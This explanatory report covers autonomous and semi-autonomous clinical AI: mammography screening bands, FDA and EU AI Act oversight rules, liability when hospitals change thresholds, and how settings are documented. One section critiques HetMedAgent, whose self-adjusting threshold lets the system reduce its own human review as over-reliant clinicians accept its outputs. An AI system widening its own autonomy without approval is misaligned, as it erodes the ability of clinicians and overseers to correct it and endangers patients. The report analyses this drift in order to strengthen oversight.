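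The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, which exceeded the trial's limit. The figures in OncoDaily's summary of the trial imply 30 more cancers found and about 190 more false alarms, or about 6 per extra cancer. Many programmes would accept that trade-off. The extra recalls came from the images that radiologists did read, since leaving the images the AI rated low-risk unread can't add recalls.

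The unread band held 19,917 examinations, including 11 cancers that the radiologists found in the ordinary way. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by the manufacturer, compares these 11 with the 54 cancers missed without AI. Radiologists using the AI strategy missed another 13 cancers in the images they read, so the fairer comparison is 24 with 54, which still favors the AI strategy.

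Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a layered picture of the breast from several X-ray angles. Based on the published workload figures, the unread band contained about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 ordinary mammograms, as in MASAI with the same software version, and about 1 per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations. The numbers are small, and tomosynthesis may have let radiologists see subtle cancers that nobody would have spotted on an ordinary mammogram. Even so, a programme that switches to tomosynthesis should not assume that a band tested on ordinary mammograms is equally safe.

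A low score is also based only on the mammogram. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. Any rule that leaves mammograms unread by clinicians needs a separate way for women with symptoms to reach a clinician.

The manufacturer states that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI screening tools comparative tables* notes that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it.

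### Systems that already decide some cases alone

In other fields, regulators and health services have let software finish a case. Four examples differ in what the software may decide and who judged it good enough.

| System | What it decides without a clinician | Who set or accepted the performance bar | What goes to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, diabetic eye screening (US) | Whether to refer the patient or repeat the test in a year | The trial plan, before the FDA authorised the device in 2018 | Positive results and patients whose images are too poor |
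| ChestLink, chest X-rays (Europe) | Which X-rays to report as normal | The manufacturer, under a European certificate of 2022 | Every X-ray that is not clearly normal |
| DERM, skin lesions (England) | Which patients can leave the urgent cancer pathway | The manufacturer, with conditions from NICE, which advises the health service | Suspicious lesions and those the software can't assess |
| Doctronic, repeat prescriptions (Utah) | Whether to renew an existing prescription | The state, in an agreement it announced in January 2026 | Uncertain cases and excluded drugs, such as strong painkillers |

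The eye system has the clearest accuracy requirements. Its trial plan required sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5% for diabetic eye disease that is more than mild. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it in US primary care practices and measured 87.2% and 90.7%, though the true sensitivity could have been as low as 82%. At the measured sensitivity, the system would miss about one in eight patients with the disease. That would be alarming in an emergency department, but here patients who test negative are due another test in 12 months, and the disease usually progresses slowly. Many patients in primary care would otherwise have had no eye examination. After a referral, an eye specialist still makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment.

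A very cautious AI system may be able to report few chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays as needing a radiologist, but could have reported only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 8% of all the X-rays, on its own. Even with that sensitivity, 10 of the 130 X-rays it would have cleared, or one in 13, were abnormal. Nearly three quarters of these patients had an abnormal X-ray. In a healthier group, the same system would clear more X-rays, and a much smaller share of those would be abnormal. A hospital should therefore judge such a product by the share of errors among the X-rays it clears, measured on the hospital's own patients.

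In England, NICE decided in 2025 that the health service could use DERM for three years while hospitals gathered more evidence. A family doctor still decides whom to refer, and dermatologists see the patients the software does not discharge. The time limit is useful because permission ends unless somebody renews it.

Utah's agreement requires physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software renews that class alone. This is a sensible way to catch frequent errors, but it can easily miss rare ones. If reviewers found no harmful errors among 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a drug that thousands of people take would have dozens of harmful renewals.

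Returning a band of cases to human review is easiest if staff can see the trigger quickly. Rereading a sample of the unread cases finds very little when errors are rare. Suppose a programme like MASAI left scores of 1 to 7 unread and radiologists reread 5% of them, about 1,500 mammograms. They would expect to find 0.3 cancers if all was well and 1.5 if the rate of missed cancers had risen fivefold, a difference too small to detect in a single year. Interval cancers are a better measure, but they take two years to appear. For earlier warnings, a programme can track the share of cases that fall into the unread band and run a stored set of known cancers through the software after every update. If the share jumps or a known cancer drops into the band, radiologists can resume reading the band until somebody finds the cause.

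### The FDA's two questions about generative AI

Unlike the systems above, which give one of a few fixed answers, generative AI can produce almost any text, and some generative systems can also carry out tasks. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by October 19.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices proposes grading each function along two axes, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Covington. The first axis is what the function does, with risk rising from giving information, through steering the user towards an action, to acting by itself. The second is what would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output, with risk rising as the consequences become more serious.

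On this scale, a program that summarises a leaflet on hay fever would rank low, and one that changed insulin doses without asking anyone would rank high. Tools in between are harder to place. A tool like Penda Health's traffic lights only advises, but bad advice about a feverish child can have severe consequences. A program that renews prescriptions acts on its own, though for many drugs an unneeded month's supply does little harm.

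The FDA suggests testing such devices with a "competency assessment" that borrows from how medical schools train and examine doctors. The device would first go through benchmark tests, then clinical confirmation that it works as intended. After it reaches patients, monitoring would be in proportion to the risk.

Covington points to three gaps in the paper. It does not say when a generative function counts as a medical device. It suggests that riskier functions need more evidence but does not specify how much for each part of the grid. It also does not explain how the grid relates to the FDA's existing device classes, which run from I (low risk) to III (high risk). A manufacturer could therefore place its product on the grid and still not know what to submit. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed rule, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

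The first axis describes what a function is meant to do, but how independently it works in practice depends on its users. If clinicians accept nearly every suggestion, an advisory tool is close to making the decisions itself. A regulator would need data on how often users catch wrong outputs to place the tool correctly.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. That could work where errors show up within days, as when a pharmacist notices a wrong dose. It would work badly for software that tells people they are healthy, because a missed diagnosis may take years to show up, as in MASAI.

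Many devices will run on another company's general-purpose model, and in the paper the FDA also asks how a manufacturer can detect and respond to updates to that model. It also asks whether agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, need extra testing and oversight. Such a system might take a dozen small actions, each harmless on its own, and the grid does not show how to grade the sequence.

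### A threshold that adjusts itself

In all these examples, people decide which cases the system handles and which go to the clinician. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, a system that adjusts this division itself. It combines GPT-4o with specialist models for heart scans and electrocardiograms to predict whether a heart patient will need hospital care, why, and for how long.

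HetMedAgent gives each case an uncertainty score. The score is the average of three parts: how unsure the most confident specialist model is, how much the specialist models disagree, and how poorly the steps of the written reasoning fit together. If the score is above a threshold, which starts at 0.5, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the system issues its recommendation without that review. (Wang and colleagues stress that even these outputs are recommendations, which clinicians can always override.)

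After each escalated case, the threshold changes:

- if the clinician accepts the decision, the threshold rises by 0.001, and the system will escalate slightly fewer cases;
- if the clinician modifies it, the threshold falls by 0.001, and the system will escalate slightly more.

Let q be the share of escalated decisions that clinicians modify. The average change per escalated case is then:

0.001 × (1 − q) − 0.001 × q = 0.001 × (1 − 2q)

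This is positive whenever q is below 50%, so the system moves toward less supervision even if clinicians correct 40 of every 100 escalated decisions. The 50% limit comes from making the two steps the same size, not from any medical reason. Equal steps treat one needless review as exactly as bad as one decision that needed correcting.

Unequal steps would fix that part. If a modification lowered the threshold k times as much as an acceptance raised it, the threshold would stop rising once q, the share of modifications, reached 1/(1 + k), or 5% with k = 19. The hospital would then have to agree on k, just as it agrees on how many false alarms one found case is worth. It would also have to decide what counts as a modification, since at k = 19 a few wording changes could send almost everything to review.

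A clinician's acceptance of a decision doesn't prove that it was right. Suppose the system escalates only hard cases, so 60% of the decisions it escalates are wrong. The table compares clinicians who check carefully with clinicians who rely too much on the system.

| Clinicians | Wrong decisions they modify | Right decisions they modify | Share modified (q) | Change in threshold after 100 escalated cases |
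|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5% | 56% | −0.012 |
| Over-reliant | 40% | 5% | 26% | +0.048 |

The system's decisions are equally bad in both rows, but it becomes more independent in the second because its reviewers miss more errors. This can lead to more over-reliance. As the threshold rises, clinicians review fewer cases, get less practice at finding errors and may take the system's growing independence as evidence that it is reliable. They then accept more of its decisions, which raises the threshold further.

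The remaining escalated cases should be harder, so a larger share of the AI's decisions on them will be wrong, and clinicians with fewer cases may have more time for each. These effects work against the rise, but they can stop it only if clinicians notice enough of the errors. If clinicians modify fewer than half of the wrong decisions, and no larger share of the right ones, q stays below 50% even when every escalated decision is wrong. Detection this low is realistic. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses rejected well under half of its wrong first choices.

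The rule also gets no feedback from cases the system handles alone. If the system wrongly classifies one of these patients as low-risk, the threshold does not fall, even if the patient is in hospital a week later. The published procedure sets no upper limit on the threshold. If the threshold rises above every uncertainty score the system produces, the system stops escalating cases, so the rule gets no more feedback and the threshold stays where it is.

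Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 613 past cases from one hospital. The system escalated 114 cases with a fixed threshold and 97 with the adjusting one. The gap in accuracy between the cases it kept and those it escalated grew, which they interpreted as better selection. But the gap can grow just because the escalated cases are harder, so it does not show that the system was right to keep 17 more.

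More importantly, the test used the true outcomes in place of clinicians' answers. The simulated reviewer never accepted a wrong decision or changed a right one, so the test left out the mistakes that could make the rule unsafe. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and another is that the system ignores how serious an error would be. They suggest that future versions combine several clinicians' answers and cap the size of the changes.

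Those measures would slow the drift, but several over-reliant clinicians can agree with each other, and capped changes still add up. At 0.001 per case, no single change is large enough for anyone to notice. But if a hospital has 100 escalated cases a day and clinicians keep modifying 30% of them, the threshold would climb from 0.5 to 0.6 in two or three days.

When a clinician accepts a recommendation for one patient, HetMedAgent also counts the acceptance as support for reducing supervision for later patients, although nobody asked the clinician about that. The system could instead propose a new threshold and leave the old one in force until a named person approves the change. That person would need evidence beyond these acceptances, above all clinicians' judgements on a random sample of the cases the system handled alone, made without seeing its answers. A temporary increase in review could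 take effect at once, since its main drawback is the extra staff time, but any reduction should wait for approval.

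## What does the law say about who may override or reconfigure a clinical AI system?

In both the European Union and the United States, a clinician's freedom to depart from an AI output for one patient is much more secure than a hospital's freedom to change a setting. The hospital's freedom depends mostly on the manufacturer, which decides what users can adjust. A hospital can have a named person approve each new threshold only if it is allowed to change the threshold.

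The EU has the more detailed rules. Its AI Act, a 2024 law that covers all sectors, classes a medical device with AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. That includes most diagnostic software. The Act's duties for these devices start on 2 August 2028, so hospitals and manufacturers do not yet have to follow the articles below.

### Overriding an output and stopping the system

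Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
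- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The list of powers in Article 14 includes overriding the system in single cases and stopping the whole system, but it does not mention changing thresholds or settings. The best argument for a right to change them is that the list uses the word "intervene" without stating a limit. But Article 14 also leaves it to the manufacturer to identify the oversight measures, both those it builds into the product and those it describes for the hospital to carry out. A manufacturer that offers an override and a stop button but locks the threshold would therefore appear to comply.

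Article 14 is about design, so it does not directly help a clinician whose hospital discourages overrides. The duties of hospitals and other deployers, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, partly help. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A doctor who needed a manager's permission for every override would hardly have that authority. If doctors had only 20 seconds per scan, they might argue that the support is missing, but the Act sets no minimum time.

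Neither article requires a hospital to show that its overseers catch errors, so a hospital could meet the wording of both with clinicians who make the AI's results worse. The system only has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and such awareness did not protect the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

### Is there a right to change the threshold?

Two other provisions could in principle give hospitals such a right. The first is Article 13, which covers the instructions that come with a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the accuracy that the manufacturer measured and that users can expect, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give the performance for specific groups of people. If a product has an adjustable threshold, the manufacturer can hardly describe the expected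 accuracy without explaining how it changes with the threshold. A hospital therefore has a good argument for demanding those figures, unless the threshold is locked and there is only one setting to describe.

The second is Article 26, which requires hospitals to use a system according to its instructions. If the instructions allow thresholds from 0.30 to 0.60, the hospital can choose any value in that range, but if they fix the threshold at 0.50, changing it breaks the rule. Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise "its own resources and activities" when it carries out the manufacturer's oversight measures. This freedom covers who reads flagged scans and how quickly, but not changes to the software.

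| What the clinician or hospital wants to do | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Reject the output for one patient | The system must make this possible |
| Stop the system | The system must make this possible, and the hospital must sometimes do it |
| Choose a threshold within the range in the instructions | Allowed, but the manufacturer need not offer a range |
| Choose a threshold outside that range | Breaks the duty to follow the instructions, and may give the hospital the manufacturer's duties |

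This can have the odd result that a hospital must switch off a system that a different threshold would have improved. Suppose an EU hospital found, as Blum and colleagues did in St. Gallen, that the general threshold missed a much larger share of cancers on one make of mammography machine than on another. The hospital could not lower the threshold for the first make unless the instructions allowed it. If following the instructions may put patients at risk, Article 26 obliges the hospital to inform the manufacturer and the authorities and to suspend the system.

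The reason for this caution is that a hospital correcting a setting based on a few dozen cancers may replace one error with another. Reporting the problem also alerts other hospitals with the same machine. But the rule works well only if manufacturers respond quickly, and the Act sets no deadline for providing a new setting.

### When a hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a hospital becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or makes a "substantial modification" to it. The definition of that term, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, amounts to a test in two steps:

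1. Did the manufacturer foresee or plan the change in its original conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements? If so, the change is not substantial.
2. If not, does the change affect whether the system meets those requirements, or does it alter the intended purpose? If it does either, it is substantial.

A threshold inside the manufacturer's tested range passes the first step. Outside that range, the answer depends on the second step, and either of its branches could apply to a hospital. A much lower threshold may reduce accuracy below the level the manufacturer demonstrated. The intended purpose also includes the "conditions of use" in the instructions, so if the manufacturer writes the range into those conditions, it is easier to argue that any departure from it changes the purpose.

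Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, examines a close parallel from recruitment. An employer lowers the cut-off of a program that ranks job applicants, using the configuration menu that the vendor supplied. No code or training data has changed, but the program's risks may have. Schnurr treats this as an open question and asks regulators to publish examples of changes that count and changes that don't, as they already do for medical device software. When he wrote, in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines. (His paper comes from CERRE, a think tank that received support or input for the series from companies including Apple and Microsoft.)

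According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, but the Act's definition of a substantial modification applies only if compliance "is affected". Whether a hospital needs a new assessment after changing a threshold without measuring the results could therefore depend on which wording a court follows.

The hospital would then need technical documentation, a risk management system and a new conformity assessment. Schnurr points out that general EU product guidance does not require repeating tests on aspects the change did not affect. Even so, measuring sensitivity at the new threshold could take a single hospital years. The original manufacturer stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical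 documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

Schnurr notes that providers can decide how broadly to define the original assessment, and that this determines who has to reassess the system later. A manufacturer can test a wide range of thresholds, which leaves hospitals free to adjust them, or save money by testing a single point, which leaves the hospital with the legal risk of every adjustment.

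Settings can also change without anyone adjusting them. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and another, on the ward, uses that estimate to set its alert threshold. To reduce false alarms, the ward program monitors high-risk patients more strictly than low-risk ones. The first program's manufacturer then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for older people. The ward program now raises alerts at different points, although its manufacturer changed nothing and never tested it with the new estimates. Probably neither company has made a substantial modification. The Act does not make clear who is responsible for the combination, but the hospital connected the two programs.

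### The 2026 amendments and the reform of device law

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The standards manufacturers need to show compliance were late, and so were the national bodies that assess it.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that Annex III systems already on the market by their start date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies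 them.

Manufacturers of AI medical devices will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main law on the safety of medical devices. Industry associations had asked for an exemption, and the European Parliament had proposed moving the device laws to a part of the Act's annex where few of the Act's duties apply directly. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise rejected this. The compromise did move machinery to that part of the annex.

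As a smaller relief, the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) let the Commission limit a duty under the AI Act where a product law already provides equivalent protection. This could spare manufacturers some duplicate paperwork, but it seems unlikely to remove the duty of human oversight, because the MDR has no equivalent duty.

A separate reform of the MDR could still change these rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying to devices only to a limited extent. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* page explains that the Commission would then have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing detailed rules under the MDR. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal.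 The member states have their own position, which TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticises for reducing independent checks. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organisations, which carry out such checks. The reform is not yet law, so hospitals should plan for August 2028 without assuming that the oversight rules will stay as they are.

Many hospitals need the extra time. In a study for the EU, only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations (cited in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*).

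### A prostate scan that no radiologist reads

Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, compare the two laws using the example of a program that checks MRI scans for significant prostate cancer. The program sorts patients into three groups. If it rates a scan negative with high confidence, that result is the final diagnosis. Scans rated negative with lower confidence go to a radiologist, as do scans that probably show cancer. The researchers class the program as high-risk under the AI Act and in the highest risk class under the MDR.

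The AI Act and the MDR overlap on most matters, such as monitoring after sale and investigating serious incidents, but differ most on oversight. The AI Act requires the hospital to appoint competent overseers and the manufacturer to let them override and interrupt the program. The MDR has only a general provision on software safety, from which a lawyer might infer a need for an override, and does not define who oversees the system or what they must do. Only the MDR, however, requires manufacturers to report significant increases in minor incidents. A slow rise in advanced cancers with low-confidence scores could therefore trigger a report under the MDR before it counted as a serious incident under either law.

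The ability to override an AI result is of little use to a patient if nobody looks at the scan. Shojaei and colleagues note that "oversight" could mean either checking each output or checking that the system works properly. They favour checking the system for scans that the AI confidently classifies as negative, because reading every scan would defeat the purpose of the program. Radiologists would instead read a random sample, and staff could send any case to a radiologist if, for example, the image was poor or new symptoms appeared.

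The text of the Act supports them. Article 14 requires two people to confirm each match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, but has no similar rule for medicine. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, which suggests strict monitoring of an automatic all-clear but not a second reading of each scan. However, a hospital that relies only on small random samples would have little evidence that its oversight works, for the same reason as in the MASAI example.

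Shojaei and colleagues analysed legal texts and collected no data from clinics. They also left out data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An all-clear that ends the search for cancer could be such a decision, in which case the patient might be entitled to ask for a radiologist, whatever the AI Act requires of the hospital.

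### The United States: reviewing a recommendation

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 14. It regulates which devices companies may sell and largely leaves doctors free to decide how to use a lawfully marketed device for a particular patient. A doctor can normally ignore an AI output because deciding whether to follow it is part of practising medicine.

Whether clinicians can check the reasoning behind an output matters for a different question, which is whether the software is a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions falls outside device regulation if it meets four conditions:

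- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not directly to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains the last condition. It recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, which patients and data it suits, how it reaches its recommendations, how well it did in testing, and when information about the patient is missing. Software for urgent decisions does not normally qualify, because the clinician has no time for such a review. The revised guidance is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend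 to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

These conditions do not give clinicians a right to an explanation. A program that fails them needs FDA authorisation unless an exemption applies, but the FDA can authorise a program whose reasoning nobody can follow if tests show that it is safe and effective. A clinician who can read an explanation may still miss an error in it, as the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues suggested. The conditions do not mention thresholds, so a hospital could buy unregulated software with full explanations and no adjustable settings.

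### User settings and planned changes by the manufacturer

For software regulated as a medical device, US law distinguishes settings the user can adjust from changes the manufacturer can make. If the FDA authorised a product with an adjustable threshold, the authorisation covers the permitted range, so a hospital can move the threshold within that range without further approval.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review to change the product itself if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, it has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

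An invented product with a default threshold of 0.50 and an authorised range from 0.30 to 0.60 shows the difference.

| Change | Who makes it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.35 | Hospital | The authorised range |
| A retrained model gets a new default of 0.42 | Manufacturer | The change control plan, if it covers this and the model passes the planned tests |
| The product starts to look for a second disease | Manufacturer | A new FDA submission |
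| The threshold moves to 0.10 | Hospital | Neither the range nor the plan |

A hospital cannot use the manufacturer's plan to justify its own change. But a plan can cover changes that differ from site to site, so a manufacturer could commit to tuning the threshold for each hospital on a stated number of local cases. This would suit small hospitals, which would get a local setting while the manufacturer remained responsible for testing it. In the EU, Article 13 similarly requires the instructions to list any changes that the manufacturer determined in advance, and these do not count as substantial modifications.

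US law also has a rough equivalent of Article 25. Under FDA regulations, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties. The FDA developed this concept largely with equipment repair and servicing in mind. It is unclear whether changing a number in a settings menu could count as remanufacturing.

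### A threshold outside the tested range

Suppose a hospital uses software that scores prostate scans from 0 to 1, and the manufacturer has tested thresholds from 0.30 to 0.60. After the software misses a cancer, the radiology department lowers the threshold to 0.10 in an administrator's menu that the manufacturer left accessible. The software then flags a man whose scan scores 0.15, and he has a biopsy that causes a serious infection and finds no cancer.

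His lawyer would first have to show that the new threshold caused the harm. With a score of 0.15, no tested threshold would have flagged him, so the change clearly led to the flag. If his score had been 0.45 and the previous threshold 0.40, he would have been flagged anyway. The biopsy also depended on a doctor recommending it and the patient agreeing. If the doctor independently found a suspicious area on the scan, the threshold may have made no difference. If the doctor relied on the flag, both the setting and the doctor's judgement contributed.

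**In the European Union**, the AI Act's duties for devices do not yet apply in December 2026, but the MDR already does. It transfers the manufacturer's obligations to anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance. It makes an exception for adapting a device to an individual patient without changing its intended purpose, but this would not cover a threshold that applies to everybody. The man would seek compensation under national law, probably by arguing that the hospital was negligent in using an untested setting.

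From August 2028, the hospital would also breach Article 26 by departing from the instructions. Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A fine does not compensate the patient, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, but a breach of the Act may still help him prove negligence. New EU product liability rules, which expressly cover software, will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer, but it is uncertain whether that includes a hospital that changes a setting for its own patients.

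The manufacturer could still be liable. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, it stops being the provider after a substantial modification only "for the purposes of this Regulation", so other laws govern claims for compensation. The Act also requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A hospital that has just missed a cancer is quite likely to lower the threshold, and the manufacturer could have prevented this by limiting the menu to the tested range.

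By changing the threshold immediately, the department also made it harder to establish why the software missed the first cancer. Shojaei and colleagues advise hospitals to preserve the scans and AI outputs after a serious incident and to avoid local fixes during the investigation. The department could have stopped using the software and had radiologists read every scan until the manufacturer responded.

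**In the United States**, the man would sue under state law. He could claim that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that the hospital configured the software negligently. A patient cannot sue merely because someone broke FDA rules, though in some states the violation can be evidence of negligence. The manufacturer would argue that the hospital altered the product, and the man would reply that the open menu made this foreseeable. Federal law blocks many claims against manufacturers of devices that went through the FDA's strictest form of approval, but most AI devices reached the market by a less demanding route that gives their makers much less protection.

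The doctor's freedom to use a device outside its authorised terms is also a weaker defence than it may seem when a department changes the threshold for every patient. That freedom concerns a doctor's decision about an individual patient, whereas the department has made a configuration decision that its doctors may not know about.

The law in both systems settles some of the responsibility. Clinicians are responsible for their own decisions, even if they followed the software. A hospital that keeps to the tested range and follows the instructions is in a much stronger position than one that does not, but it can still be negligent if it ignores signs that the setting works badly. The manufacturer is responsible for defects in the product it supplied.

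Courts have yet to settle how responsibility is divided after an unauthorised change, including whether a hospital that sets a new threshold can be treated as a manufacturer, how far an open settings menu adds to the supplier's liability, and how to share the blame when a doctor could have rejected the flag. The law offers even less help to a patient whose biopsy came too late because the extra flags had filled the waiting list. That patient may have been harmed more than the man with the infection, but would find it very hard to prove that the new threshold was the cause.

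## How should control over settings be specified and documented?

Disputes over unauthorised changes are less likely to arise, and easier to settle, if everyone knows beforehand who may change each setting and by how much. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 lists in detail what to document. It makes non-binding recommendations to manufacturers seeking the agency's authorisation for devices with AI. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA had given it lower priority on an earlier list.

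### What should a manufacturer disclose about each setting?

The FDA draft deals with settings in two places. The device description, which goes to the agency, should cover everything a user can configure. The labelling, which goes to users, should explain when to choose each configuration and how well the device performs in it.

| What the manufacturer should describe | A failure this helps prevent |
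|---|---|
| Every configurable element, such as alert thresholds, inputs and image overlays | A hospital checks the threshold but overlooks a change to the data feed |
| Who may change each element, and with what training | An administrator raises a threshold to stop complaints about alerts, without knowing how many more cases the software will miss |
| Whether the setting applies to a patient, a site or a network | An emergency department adjusts its threshold and unknowingly changes it at five other hospitals |
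| How users can tell what is selected | A doctor reads "negative" without knowing that the system is set to high specificity |
| Preset operating points, their performance ranges and how the manufacturer chose them | A buyer picks "high sensitivity" by name and then finds that it flags a third of all scans |
| Results for subgroups at each operating point | A setting works well on average but misses many cases on one make of machine |
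| When each configuration is appropriate | A screening programme copies a setting from a specialist clinic, and nearly all its alerts are false |
| How a setting could affect users' decisions | Radiologists who see more marks start to report findings that are not there |
| When users must recalibrate, and how they can recognise the need | A threshold stays in force after an upgrade has shifted the scores |

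Doctors could realistically misread a "negative" result if the screen doesn't show the software's setting, because the setting affects how often a scan without an alert contains disease. In May 2025, the FDA cleared a version of Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage that looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, on CT scans (FDA, 2025). It has a default setting and four others. The most sensitive setting has 95.6% sensitivity and 88.2% specificity, and the most specific has 86.3% sensitivity and 97.7% specificity. The published predictive value implies about 25 dissections per 1,000 scans. At that rate, about 1 in 780 scans without an alert would show a dissection at the most sensitive setting, compared with 1 in 280 at the most specific.

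The words on the screen matter too. When the FDA (2026) cleared a triage tool for strokes on brain CT scans, the indications included a caution that a missing notification does not rule out the finding. On the screen, "no alert" conveys this better than "negative". A doctor on a night shift is also much more likely to see a caution beside the image than one in the manual.

Subgroup results at every operating point are probably the hardest item to supply. In Aidoc's study, 205 of the 509 scans showed a dissection, and only 73 of those were from women. If the measured sensitivity among women at the most specific setting matched the overall 86.3%, the true value could still be anywhere from about 77% to 92%. Dividing the women by age or scanner would leave even fewer cases. The public summary gives results at each operating point only for all patients together.

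RAPS reported that two US industry associations objected that the draft is one-size-fits-all and does not address simpler systems. This objection seems weak for settings, since a product with a locked threshold has little to describe. It is stronger for the subgroup results, because a manufacturer that offers five operating points has to do much more analysis than one that offers a single point. If the final guidance makes adjustable products too expensive to document, manufacturers may lock the settings.

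The draft calls for information on who can change a threshold, but not for a hospital record of who changed it, why, or on what evidence, so a hospital needs its own document for that. It can also write the FDA's list into a purchase contract now, whether or not the agency finishes the guidance on time.

### Presets or a slider?

A manufacturer can offer a few preset operating points or a slider that moves to any threshold. The FDA (2025) clearance summary for Annalise Enterprise, a chest X-ray triage tool, shows the data buyers need to compare presets. The manufacturer tested the tool on 3,252 cases from four US hospital network sites and reported sensitivity and specificity at three to five thresholds for each finding. The table uses three of the five pneumothorax thresholds, with invented names. Its last two columns assume that 20 of every 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax.

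| Preset | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found per 1,000 X-rays | False alarms per 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 0.20 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 19.4 | 116 |
| Balanced | 0.30 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 19.0 | 58 |
| High specificity | 0.40 | 90.7% | 96.7% | 18.1 | 32 |

Moving from high specificity to balanced adds about 30 false alarms for each extra pneumothorax found. Moving from balanced to high sensitivity adds about 138 per extra case. A hospital that would accept 50 false alarms per extra case should choose the balanced preset. A false alarm only means that a radiologist reads an X-ray sooner than necessary, and the tool never lowers an X-ray's priority. But each X-ray that moves up the queue makes others wait longer.

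A slider can be as well tested as presets. Raising a threshold never increases sensitivity, so on the test images a pneumothorax threshold of 0.33 must have a sensitivity between the 95.0% measured at 0.30 and the 93.1% measured at 0.35. The summary gives no results below 0.20 or above 0.40, so the main danger is a slider that goes outside that range.

Presets are much easier to explain than a freely adjustable threshold. A department can teach its staff what three settings do and put the expected number of alerts next to each one. In the study by Zając and colleagues, radiologists could move a threshold freely but found the numbers arbitrary.

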